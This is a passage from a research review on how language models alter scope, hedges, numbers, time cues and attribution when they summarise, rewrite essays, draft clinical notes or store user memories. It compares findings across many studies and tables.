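In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made the summaries worse, multiplying the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.9 compared with the plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0 improved them, reducing the odds by 76%. In Belem and colleagues' sentence-rewriting experiments, by contrast, extra instructions reduced certainty distortion and removing randomness increased it.

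The results may differ partly because the studies measured different changes, and the same edit can look worse on one measure and better on the other. In the coffee example, the full summary began "The results suggest". Peters and Chin-Yee count the sentence as broader because it changed to the present tense. A certainty judge might well score it as less certain than the original, which simply reported what happened.

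A summary counts as broad if any of its result claims is broad, so longer summaries have more chances to count as broad. An accuracy prompt could therefore raise the rate of broad summaries if it led models to include more findings. The statistical analysis didn't control for length, so it can't rule this out.

Llama 3.3 70B is the only model that appears in both studies, and the accuracy prompt raised its count only from 71 to 73. The increase was much larger for DeepSeek (29 to 67) and ChatGPT-4o (48 to 61), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 14 to 8. The studies' conflicting results on prompts may therefore be due to the choice of models.

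The wording of the instruction probably matters too. "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't mention scope, and a model could treat a broader claim as accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest instead that naming the error made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Vague wording can't be the full explanation, because in Belem and colleagues' news task, about three quarters of the reduction in distortion came from general instructions about meaning and hallucination, before the prompt mentioned certainty.

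Singha Roy and colleagues found that instructions to match claims to the evidence reduced overstatement, most of all when the model had the full documents. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that were materially overstated.

| Condition | GPT 5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29 | 61 |
| Web search with instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents with instructions | 12 | 25 |

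The temperature results are harder to reconcile. The starting points differed, since Belem and colleagues compared temperature 0 with temperature 1. Another possible explanation is that a model's most likely wording might keep the past tense of a medical abstract but replace "may be" with "is". In that case both findings could be correct, and using temperature 0 for important summaries, as Peters and Chin-Yee advise, would preserve the scope of a finding but lose its hedges. Neither study scored the same summaries for both scope and certainty, which would be necessary to test this.

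## Whether exact and rounded numbers survive a rewrite

The dulaglutide summary in Peters and Chin-Yee's study dropped the doses and the 26-week limit, so it lost numbers as well as scope. The largest count of such losses comes from Nakajima and Mizuno, who had models rewrite 4,000 research abstracts. They mainly wanted to test software that detects AI-written text, but they also measured how many of the original numerals each rewrite kept. Like most work on this question, their study used published documents rather than users' own messages.

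### Numerals in rewritten abstracts

The abstracts appeared in the journal *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018, with equal numbers from the health, life, physical and social sciences. The 23 model versions were all from OpenAI, Meta or Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026. The study did not include Anthropic's Claude models.

To rewrite each abstract, the model first compressed it into bullet points. A second request gave it only those bullet points and asked for an abstract of no more than 250 words that a general reader could follow. Neither prompt mentioned numbers. If the model left a figure out of the bullet points, it could restore that figure only by guessing.

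Llama 4 Maverick kept the fewest numerals, 74.8% on average, and Muse-Glimmer kept the most, 90.4%. Both are Meta models. These averages are inflated because the 1,293 abstracts without numerals automatically score 100%. Without those abstracts, the averages range from about 63% to 86%.

For every version, at least 2,000 of the 4,000 rewrites kept all of the original's numerals, but that count includes the 1,293 abstracts that had no numerals to lose. So at least 707 of the 2,707 abstracts with numerals (26%) kept them all, and up to 74% may have lost some. For Llama 4 Maverick, the average loss among abstracts with numerals was about 37%. No abstract can lose more than all of its numerals, so the share that lost some must be between about 37% and 74%.

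A rewrite can drop a numeral and still keep the fact. Suppose an abstract reports that 1,247 patients recovered. A model might write that "many patients recovered", which is vaguer. It might also round the number to "about 1,200", which is less precise but marked as approximate, or to "1,200", with no sign that it was rounded. The program counts all of these as losses, along with harmless changes of format, and the study doesn't report how common each one was.

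Human journalists often change the form of a number without changing its value. In *NumHG* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), annotators traced the numbers in news headlines back to the articles. Journalists had copied 65% of them directly, turned words into digits for 17%, changed the notation for 8% and rounded 3%. Most of the rest came from simple arithmetic. Some of the numerals missing from the *PNAS* rewrites were probably converted harmlessly too, although writers have less reason to convert numbers in an abstract than in a headline.

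Lack of space can't fully explain the losses, since 63.7% of the rewrites were longer than their originals. A general similarity check would also have missed the losses, because every version's rewrites averaged about 0.90 or more on a measure where pairs of unrelated abstracts averaged 0.11.

A stricter procedure can prevent missing numerals. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to paraphrase maths questions, with instructions to preserve all numbers exactly so that the answers would stay the same. A program then compared the numerals in the two versions and repeated the request until they matched. This check would still accept a question in which "at least 12" had become "12".

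### What two readers found in 80 rewrites

Nakajima and a research assistant also read 80 of the rewrites, GPT-5's and Llama 4 Maverick's versions of the same 40 abstracts. They didn't know which model had written each one, and they took separate notes on any changes that recurred.

Both readers noticed that the rewrites dropped specific details, a category that covers numbers, method names, species and examples. One rewrite left out the name of a technique, amino acid-coded mass tagging. Only one reader noted that rewrites added procedures, mechanisms or numbers as if they were facts from the study, such as a titration procedure that the original never mentioned. A model has an obvious opportunity to add such details when it expands a short list of bullet points into a full abstract.

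The rewrite that dropped "weakly" from a reported increase is harder to classify. It made the claim less specific, because an increase can be weak or strong. But in practice it probably also exaggerates the result, because readers may well assume that an unqualified increase was large enough to matter.

The two readers recorded types of change but did not count how often a rewrite altered the substance of an abstract, so their notes can't show whether added numbers are rare or common.

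### Which numbers disappear first

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) tested whether some kinds of numbers are more fragile than others. The researchers wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and passed it through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, each asking the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran the whole chain 100 times.

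The $4.7 million budget and counts such as 12,000 square feet mostly survived to the final step, when the text had shrunk to about 50 words. Percentages and the project's two-year duration disappeared from half of the chains within one to three steps.

The kind of number may matter less than its role in the story. The budget is the main news, while the percentages come from an opinion poll and a cost overrun on an older project. The experiment used one article with only one sum of money and one duration, so we can't tell from it whether the kind of number or its role explains the result. A model asked for the important parts may also be right to drop a poll result. Dropping the duration is more worrying, because the same budget is a very different commitment over two years than over one.

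### Wrong quantities in summaries

A summary can also get a number wrong. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) was an early attempt to fix this in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Its system, HERMAN, took several candidate summaries from the same model and chose the one whose quantities the article best supported.

Some examples in the HERMAN paper show how a bound can become an exact figure. An article said that a bookmaker's shares "fell more than 5%". The original summary said they fell 6%, and the summary HERMAN chose said 7%. Three volunteers all preferred 6% because it was closer to 5%. But both summaries made the claim more exact, and nothing in the quoted passage supported either number.

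In another example, a tax on insurance was to rise from 6% to 9.5%. HERMAN selected a summary in which premiums would increase "by 9.5%", and the volunteers preferred it to one with "by 9%". The 9.5% figure matches the article, but the tax rate rises by only 3.5 percentage points, and the summary applies the increase to premiums instead of the tax.

The volunteers compared 37 pairs of summaries and agreed unanimously on 19. They preferred HERMAN's choice in 12 of those and the original in 7. A fair coin would produce at least 12 heads in 19 tosses about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the system helped.

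Paraphrasing models of the period had similar problems. In *'John ate 5 apples' != 'John ate some apples'*, V. Gupta and colleagues (2022) gave the example of a problem in which students must work out how long Alex takes to travel 100 km from New York at 20 km per hour. The model Pegasus kept the 100 km, dropped the speed and the question, and added New Jersey as the destination. They trained a scoring model to reject such paraphrases, partly on problems in which "some" or "many" had replaced a number.

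A correct number can also end up attached to the wrong fact. Huang and colleagues tested headlines for a story about an Australian town where all 11 residents were under investigation over a disappearance. Two models used the right number but wrote that all 11 were "top suspects", although the article named only three. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later improved accuracy by training a model to work out the topic, the people or things involved and any calculation before writing the headline (*Teaching Large Language Models Number-Focused Headline Generation With Key Element Rationales*).

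#### Training on numerical tasks

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested whether more practice with numbers helps a model get quantities right, as it should if the errors come from poor arithmetic. They trained a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 examples of financial writing, then trained it further on 2,500 examples of financial questions and calculations. They asked each version to summarise 240 financial texts, half of which contained no absolute amounts. A program flagged any sum of money in a summary that it couldn't trace to the text. The table shows the percentage of summaries with at least one flagged sum.

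| Source texts | Original model | Financial writing | Writing plus numerical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 240 | 5.4 | 82.5 | 90.8 |
| Synthetic, no amounts | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Real, no amounts | 2.5 | 90.0 | 70.0 |
| Synthetic, with amounts | 0 | 58.8 | 95.0 |
| Real, with amounts | 35.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 |

Training on financial writing caused most of the errors. The trained models had apparently learned stock phrases and figures, and inserted them regardless of the source. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries by the model with numerical training. When a text contains no amounts, almost any sum in the summary is invented, so the jump in invented amounts from near zero to 90% or more is convincing.

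The evidence that numerical tasks made things worse is less clear. The overall rate rose from 82.5% to 90.8%, but the whole increase came from synthetic texts with amounts, and the rate fell on excerpts from real company filings. The program also flagged some correctly copied figures, which Li and Liu say explains the original model's 35% on real filings with amounts.

Li and Liu also trained a version on 3,500 examples of financial writing to check whether the larger amount of training was responsible. Its rate was lower, at 64.6%, but it often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented figures. At the least, practice with calculations did not teach the model to leave out sums it had no source for.

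### Whether "about", "nearly" and "at least" survive

No published study appears to have measured how often models keep "about", "nearly", "at least" or "up to" when they restate a number, or how often they round a figure without saying so. Studies that count numerals can't detect a missing "about". In Ghafouri and Ferrara's article, the renovation would create "an estimated 35 new jobs", but they tracked only the 35, not the word "estimated".

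The missing evidence matters because these words limit a number in different ways. A caterer may bring too little food if a rewritten note omits "at least" from "at least 40 guests", or too much if it omits "up to" from "up to 40 guests". A single overall rate for dropped words would combine these opposite errors.

Replacing an approximator with a range can also change its meaning. *Explaining vague language* (2024) considers a speaker who can rule out attendances of 0 and 80, thinks 40 most likely, and is unsure about the values between. "Between 1 and 79 people" omits the speaker's best guess, while "exactly 40" omits the uncertainty. The paper proves that, in this case, "around 40" brings a listener's beliefs closer to the speaker's than any exact number or range can.

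Tests of error detectors usually plant errors much larger than a missing "nearly". *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of novels, gives the example of changing "60 minutes" to "one minute". Katwe and colleagues swapped numbers to create their deliberately bad summaries. A detector could do well on these tests and still overlook the smaller change.

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators ask whether any possible evidence would support one version of a claim but not the other. Under this rule, even changing 20% to 20.0001% counts as altering the claim. Dropping "about" from "about 40" would usually count too, because a head count of 41 supports only the original.

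The closest available test concerns fact-checking. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) gave models claims with evidence and asked whether each claim was true. It made some true claims less precise while keeping them true, for example by changing "1,025 dollars" to "about 1000 dollars" or "25 percent" to "between 20 and 30 percent". The table shows the percentage of true claims that three of the models accepted.

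| Model | Original claim | Rounded with "about" | Given as a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 68.8 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7 | 60.7 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

The columns don't contain exactly the same claims, because only some could be rounded or turned into a range. But GPT-4o's acceptance barely changed when the researchers spelled numbers out in words, so an unfamiliar format alone doesn't explain its drop. The two models with large drops seem to have treated some honest approximations as errors. Such a model, if used to check summaries, might reject "about 1,000" as a restatement of 1,025, even though "about" marks the figure as rounded. GPT-5 made this mistake much less often, but recognising that "about 1,000" fits the evidence is a different task from keeping "about" when writing.

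Evidence about whether models tend to round silently is even more indirect. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions avoid round numbers when asked to pick any number from a range. But in *CBEval* (2024), a model that graded 1,000 student essays out of 100 favoured multiples of five. In both cases the model chose the number itself, so we can't predict from either result what it would do with a user's figure.

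## Changes seen in published papers and people's own essays

In most experiments so far, researchers chose both the text and the prompt. Published writing shows what happens when people use models for their own purposes, and there is far more of it than any experiment could produce. But a published paper rarely comes with the draft its author gave the model, so readers can't tell which words the model changed. Essays and medical notes can be more informative because researchers sometimes have an earlier version to compare them with.

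### Hedging in machine-learning papers

For *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) collected 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They compared how often ten hedges, including "may", "could", "suggest" and "likely", appeared in abstracts before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The rate fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%. The rate for seven assertive words, such as "show", "prove" and "outperform", barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25.

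The average abstract had 177 words in both periods, so hedging fell from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. With so many papers, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the effect size is only −0.081 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the hedging rates of abstracts in the two periods overlap almost entirely.

Jang and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with editing by language models. They argue that if researchers' norms had simply become bolder, assertive words would have become more common as hedges became rarer. Changing "may improve" to "improves" removes a hedge without adding a word from the list of assertive words, and models often made this kind of edit in controlled experiments.

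People can also write more boldly just by leaving out hedges, which weakens this argument. The list of assertive words also omits "reveal", although the phrase "analysis reveals that" became 3.8 times as common in the same abstracts. Authors mostly use words like "achieve" and "outperform" to report benchmark scores, so the frequency of these words is weak evidence of how sure the authors were.

A before-and-after comparison also leaves several other explanations open:

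- Hedging may already have been declining before ChatGPT.
- Topics may have changed. A paper that reports a benchmark score may need fewer hedges than one that proposes a theory.
- Different people may be writing the papers. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of human–computer interaction papers, warns that raw word counts mix changes in writing with changes in who writes.
- Authors may have picked up a model's style from reading or conversation, without using a model to edit the paper.
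- The sample changed. Two of the four conferences appear only in the later period.

The last explanation can't account for the whole drop, because hedging also fell by 31.1% within NeurIPS and 20.7% within ICLR, the two conferences that appear in both periods. The ICLR comparison may be skewed, though, because the earlier years probably include rejected submissions that the later years leave out. The dataset has 3,783 ICLR papers for 2023 and only 2,258 for 2024, although the conference was growing.

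### Testing the other explanations

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, tested whether hedging was simply following an existing trend. They analysed 638,937 abstracts of preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review, and fitted this formula to the monthly averages:

monthly average = b₀ + b₁ × t + b₂ × I + b₃ × T

Here t counts months from the start, I switches from 0 to 1 in November 2022, and T counts the months after that. The slope before ChatGPT is b₁, and b₃ is the change in slope afterwards. If hedging had fallen at a steady rate throughout, a before-and-after comparison would show a drop, but b₃ would be zero.

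The slope for hedging became more negative in the three groups of arXiv preprints, changing by −1.31 for artificial intelligence, −0.98 for statistics and −0.56 for quantitative biology. These changes are in pre-ChatGPT standard deviations per year. On medRxiv, a server for medical papers, the change was +0.81, so hedging moved upwards relative to its earlier trend.

The medical result probably isn't due to a lack of model use, because other suspected signs of model use, such as em dashes and the word "underscore", increased sharply on medRxiv. The earlier trend on medRxiv may be unreliable, since the data begin in June 2019 and most of the months before ChatGPT fall within the Covid-19 pandemic. Hubarava and Ineichen don't attribute any individual change to models, but their results at least show that the decline in machine learning can't be assumed to hold for every field.

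Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, studied 149,452 engineering abstracts from 2000 to 2025. They listed words that suddenly became more common after 2022 and classified an abstract as likely model-influenced if it contained at least two common words from the list and two rare ones. Hedging fell from about 2024, mostly in those abstracts, with a smaller decline in the others.

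We would expect this if models were removing hedges. But the common words on the list include "demonstrate" and "enhance", so the method may select authors who write confidently, whether or not they used a model.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares language-technology papers from before and after ChatGPT, and has models improve 3,000 extracts from the older papers. If the same change appears in both comparisons, models are a more likely cause. Both showed a shift towards more complex words, such as "enhance" instead of "improve". In a similar experiment on hedges, Belem and colleagues tested models on abstracts from 2020, and the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Together with SciZoom's counts, this makes model editing a plausible cause of some of the decline in hedges in machine-learning papers, but doesn't show how much.

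### Essays with weaker positions

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a change that seems to be in the opposite direction. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" Fifty-five of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, and the other 45 had to write without a model.

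The researchers classified 28 of the 55 participants as light users. These participants said the model had generated less than 40% of their text, and their chat logs supported this. The other 27 were heavy users. GPT-4o then labeled each essay as for, against or neutral.

The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the group without a model. For example, if 40% of the essays written without a model were neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because there were few heavy users. In this example, relabeling one of their essays would change the 68.9% figure by about 9 points.

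The result also doesn't prove that the model caused the neutrality. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants decided how much to use it, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. Comparing all 55 participants who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the generated essays don't convey what their users thought. However, the questions they asked before the task were about AI and writing habits, not money and happiness, so there is no earlier opinion to compare with each essay. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as the people who wrote alone.

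#### Editing essays from 2021

The heavy users' essays were mostly new text. A second test was closer to restating what someone had already written. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised the essay after feedback from an expert, so the researchers could compare the students' revisions with those of GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

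The researchers measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that similar texts are close together. The students' revisions shifted the meaning of their essays slightly, in various directions. The models' revisions shifted it further and mostly in the same direction, towards supporting self-driving cars.

A model could change an argument even when asked to revise for grammar. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the "persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude's version says that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America isn't ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit deletes "perhaps", reverses the student's reason, and turns a general objection into a temporary one.

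How often this happens is less clear. In the main tests, the models also received the expert's feedback, which could ask for changes to claims and evidence, so a model that went beyond grammar may have been following that feedback. On one embedding measure, grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 without the feedback, compared with 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini with it.

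The paper also reports large changes after requests for "minimal" edits, but the instruction in the prompt was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which invites the model to change nearly every sentence.

Embeddings also can't show whether an edit changed a claim or only its style. A new tone can move an essay's embedding a long way, while swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" might hardly move it. The examples are therefore better evidence than the measured distances that grammar edits can change a writer's position, although the researchers chose them to illustrate the problem.

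#### Weaker positions and fewer hedges

Heavy users' essays were less likely to take a side, and the grammar edit weakened a student's opposition to self-driving cars, which complicates any claim that models always make text more definite. But a text can take a weaker position without containing more hedges. When one participant asked how money leads to happiness, GPT-4o mini replied that the relationship "is complex and multifaceted", which takes no side but contains no hedge.

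The grammar edit weakened the student's position by making the objection temporary, and it made the conclusion sound more certain by deleting "perhaps". A judge rating certainty might record only the second change, and a judge rating the essay's overall stance might record only the first.

Models sometimes strengthen positions too. Another student set out arguments on both sides and concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars came to the forefront. In a general revision, GPT-5 mini removed the specific arguments against the cars and called further investment and deployment "the responsible course".

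Revisions can also change whose opinion a statement appears to be. In general revisions, the models cut the number of pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students changed theirs very little. Some of the lost pronouns may have come from phrases like "I think", which mark a claim as one person's view. The researchers didn't count these phrases, so we don't know how many disappeared.

### What patients say and what the note records

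AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. They provide a better test of restatement because an auditor can compare the note with a transcript. But most audits don't look for changes in precision. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians checked 356 notes from real clinics for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias. No category was specifically for a lost "maybe" or a changed onset time. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* lists "generalizations" as an error in three of six products, but reports only whether each product made the error at least once.

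Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations came from recorded or simulated encounters and scripts, not from live clinics. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for errors, then two models tried to refute each one it had rated important, and a third settled disagreements. Of 5,898 possible errors, 618 survived, and 31% of the notes contained at least one of these.

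Several groups of errors involve times, amounts or certainty:

| Change | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative time given a calendar date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became a specific date |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing still to be arranged became one performed that day |
| Symptom details invented or reversed | 28 | 12 | The note added that symptoms affected sleep |
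| Diabetes results altered | 21 | 4 | "About 7.7" per cent became 7.0 |
| Vague onset given a year | 21 | 2 | "Last December" became December 2025 |
| Options recorded as orders | 14 | 4 | A choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions |

These numbers overstate how many separate errors there were, because different searches could find the same one. The 44 date findings, for example, represent about 20 distinct errors. The date errors are also the least worrying group. A scribe in a real clinic has the appointment date and can correctly replace "yesterday", whereas these products used the day the researchers ran the recording. The invented years are harder to excuse, because the year in the example contradicted the patient's stated age.

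Fox and colleagues don't report separate rates for lost hedges or changed frequencies. In one of their examples, a limit moved to the wrong number. A patient was to take "up to two" 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note said "500mg up to four times daily", which halved the maximum dose.

The category closest to certainty distortion is plans or possibilities written as done or definite. The search for this error proposed 552 cases, but only 25 survived review, the lowest rate of any category. The reviewing models had instructions to reject a case if they could reasonably defend the note. The table contains more than 25 cases because other searches also found such errors.

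When the researchers used a more lenient instruction on a fifth of the notes, the reviewer accepted at least 63% of cases in every category with enough examples. At that rate, the total for all 552 cases would be about 350 instead of 25. Two clinicians also judged 13 of the rejected errors, from various categories, and considered all 13 genuine. The count of 25 is probably too low, but the right number depends on how strict a reader should be.

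The study also has no human-written notes from the same consultations, so it can't show whether doctors would have made fewer of these changes.

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the draft and final versions of 62,811 sections of notes from clinics in California, where doctors edited drafts from two AI scribes. In the passages they rewrote, doctors added hedging where there had been none in 4,803 sections and removed all of it in 3,135. The most common swap was "likely" to "possibly", which they made 71 times.

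This could mean that the drafts were too confident, but much of the increase seems to come from doctors writing more. The rewritten passages were about 43% longer and had about 49% more hedging terms, so the number of hedges per word hardly changed. The researchers' list of hedges also includes ordinary words like "or" and "if". The swaps from "likely" to "possibly" are clearer evidence of softening, but doctors may hedge more in writing than in speech, partly for legal protection. The researchers compared the drafts with final notes, not with transcripts, so we can't tell from the study whether "likely" was the doctor's word or the model's.

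## What memory systems store of a user's words

Memory consolidation is the step in which an assistant turns a conversation into short notes that it will read later. The reader is usually a model that has never seen the conversation, so it can't correct the notes from memory as a doctor who was in the room can correct an AI scribe's note. Tests of this step provide the most direct evidence of what models do to users' own statements, although researchers invented most of the statements in these tests.

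### Why a later reader can't recover a lost qualifier

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory system's work into steps. The system extracts notes from a conversation, updates older notes, retrieves the relevant ones when the user asks something, and passes them to a model that writes the answer. If the extraction step drops a word and the system doesn't keep the conversation, that word is unavailable to every later step.

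If a memory system stores both "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida" as "The user works at Corvida", even a capable model can't tell later which user hinted, by saying "am working", that the job was temporary. The model could treat every old note with caution by checking it with the user, but then it would interrupt both users equally often.

Memory systems also store wrong or invented facts. Chen and colleagues checked extracted notes for these errors and found that accuracy was below 62% for every system they could score, but they didn't measure lost qualifiers.

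*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their chat histories. The researchers found no explicit request to remember anything in 96% of cases. GPT-4o rated 77% of the memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana".

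Most of these memories were therefore close to what users had said. But the rating scale had no category for a missing hedge or time limit, so "The user works at Corvida" could count as a good paraphrase of "I am working at Corvida".

### Matched statements about temporary facts

Panthi and colleagues built LAPSE to detect this kind of loss. In the main test, a user gives a "quick life update", such as "I'm working at Corvida", and asks for podcast recommendations. The model then writes concise notes about the user for future sessions. The researchers repeat the conversation with "I work at Corvida" and compare the notes. The statements cover eight kinds of fact, including where someone is staying, what they drive and which class they are taking.

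Panthi and colleagues use "flattening" to describe a note that changes the "-ing" form to the plain present tense. In 210 of 381 pairs, three models chosen in advance flattened the "-ing" statement but left the matching plain statement unchanged. They never did the opposite, which would be adding an "-ing" form to the plain statement and leaving the other unchanged. Across all 11 models in the study, only the "-ing" statement was changed in 722 of 1,397 pairs, and the opposite again never happened. Rates of flattening ranged from 37% for Grok 4.6 to 68% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

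Writing style alone could explain the perfect one-way split. Notes about users are usually in the plain present tense ("The user drives a van"), so a model that put every statement into that style would produce the same pattern. Panthi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measured the loss without establishing its cause. A later reader of the notes loses the same information whatever the cause.

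The models also flattened statements about some kinds of facts more often than others. DeepSeek V4 Flash flattened all 16 statements about lodging, and GPT-5.6 Luna flattened none of them. All three main models often flattened statements about vehicles and workplaces but rarely those about projects.

#### "For now" and "at the moment"

"For now" marks something as temporary much more explicitly than a verb form does. Panthi and colleagues therefore added "for now" or "at the moment" to plain statements and checked whether the notes kept the phrase. The table shows the percentage of notes that lost each cue.

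| Writer | "-ing" form | "For now" | "At the moment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55 | 34 | 46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42 | 83 | 80 |

DeepSeek and GLM usually replaced the phrase with a date. The date helps a reader work out how old the fact is, but it doesn't show that the user expected the situation to change, since a lease and a week on a friend's sofa could have the same date.

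These results are harder to dismiss as a matter of style, because "The user works at Corvida for now" is a perfectly ordinary note.

#### Statements from other conversations

The researchers also tested 104 statements they had not written. Some came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the rest from two benchmarks of long conversations. One WildChat user wrote, "from yesterday I'm staying at my parent's place".

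When the present "-ing" form was the only time cue, the three models flattened 17% (5 of 29) to 33% (9 of 27) of statements. They lost the cue in about half of statements like "I have been taking", but in only 9% to 18% of those that gave a duration. Flattening is therefore not an artefact of LAPSE's templates, though it was less common in these present-tense statements than in the invented ones. The results can't show how often users lose information this way, because the sample is small, one person read the labels, and the researchers had searched for temporary statements.

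#### Memory software

Developers often add memory to an assistant with ready-made software that comes with its own instructions for writing notes. Panthi and colleagues ran three such systems on LAPSE statements.

| System | Model writing the notes | "-ing" statements flattened |
|---|---|---|
| mem0 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49 of 128 |
| mem0 | Gemini 3 Flash | 15 of 128 |
| Graphiti | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 of 95 |
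| Letta | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62 of 90 |

The choice of model mattered even more for explicit phrases. With DeepSeek, mem0 dropped "at the moment" from 104 of 128 notes and "for now" from 91. With Gemini, it dropped "at the moment" from 1 and "for now" from 22. Gemini also added "currently" to 16 plain statements about a cello on loan.

Of Graphiti's 47 flattened notes, 40 were identical, character for character, to the note it wrote for the matching plain statement, so they kept no trace of how the original differed.

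### What later models do with the verb

To find out whether the lost cue matters, Panthi and colleagues gave other models a dated note, a user request and two tools. One tool completed the request with the remembered fact, and the other asked the user to confirm it first. The models were told to act if they could rely on the fact being current and to ask if it might be out of date. The notes came in 291 pairs, and the two notes in each pair differed only in the verb, as in "user works at Corvida" and "user is working at Corvida".

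| Reader | Age of note | Acted on "works" notes | Acted on "is working" notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8 months | 64% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 month | 46% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 month | 53% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 months | 58% | 66% |

The difference was statistically significant for GLM and Gemini but not for DeepSeek. Kimi, which the researchers added after the main test, acted more often on the notes that implied a temporary situation. The verb made no difference in three other models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked for confirmation of every note at least a month old, and Gemma 4 31B never asked.

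Because the researchers chose each note's age so that the reader would sometimes act and sometimes ask, the overall rates can't be compared between models. They also didn't test whether acting without asking led to a mistake. The GLM result still shows that changing a verb can determine whether a user gets a chance to correct an old fact.

A note's verb can change a model's estimate of whether the note is still true without reliably changing whether the model uses it. In a separate exploratory test, three models estimated from 0 to 100 how likely an eight-month-old note was to still be true. All three gave "-ing" notes lower estimates, by 16 to 32 points on average, but only two also became reliably less likely to use the fact.

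Extra information can mislead a reader too. Graphiti has a field for the date when a fact stops being true and leaves it empty if the user gave no end date. When the researchers displayed the empty field as "valid until: not set", every reader became more confident that a temporary fact still held.

### Who said it and how sure they were

A stored note can also lose the source of a claim. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested how remarks about Alice, an invented colleague who had become an administrator, were stored. In one message, the news followed a complaint about the coffee machine: "Alice made admin last Friday, anyway talk soon." The memory system mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026," without recording that the claim came from a message.

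Kwon describes this as turning a hedged remark into a confident fact, but none of the five remarks in this test contained a word like "probably" or "maybe", and one began "Just confirming". The notes did omit the casual setting, and often omitted that the information was only something someone had said. Replacing "last Friday" with a date may even have been an improvement.

The same problem affects a test in which Kwon swapped the model that wrote mem0's notes. With each of four models, at least four of the five notes contained no marker of uncertainty. Since the remarks didn't contain one either, this mainly shows that the models rarely added caution. The models differed more in how often they removed every sign of who had made the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 70B did so in all five notes, Qwen 2.5 72B in four, and GPT-4o mini in two.

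Kwon's test of another memory system, Zep, did use real hedges, in messages about 12 invented people. When the message said that someone was "probably an admin", Zep never stored this as fact. When the message said "rumor has it" that someone had been promoted, Zep stored the promotion as fact in 11 of 12 cases. It did so in all 12 when the message attributed the claim to someone. Zep also kept the original message, so a developer could still give it to the later model.

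*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), a later paper, suggests that this kind of loss depends on what people are talking about. Among flawed notes based on conversational hearsay, 55% kept a claim but lost its source, its uncertainty or a similar limit. The share was 7% among flawed notes based on business email, where invented or wrongly inferred details were far more common.

#### When nobody stores the correction

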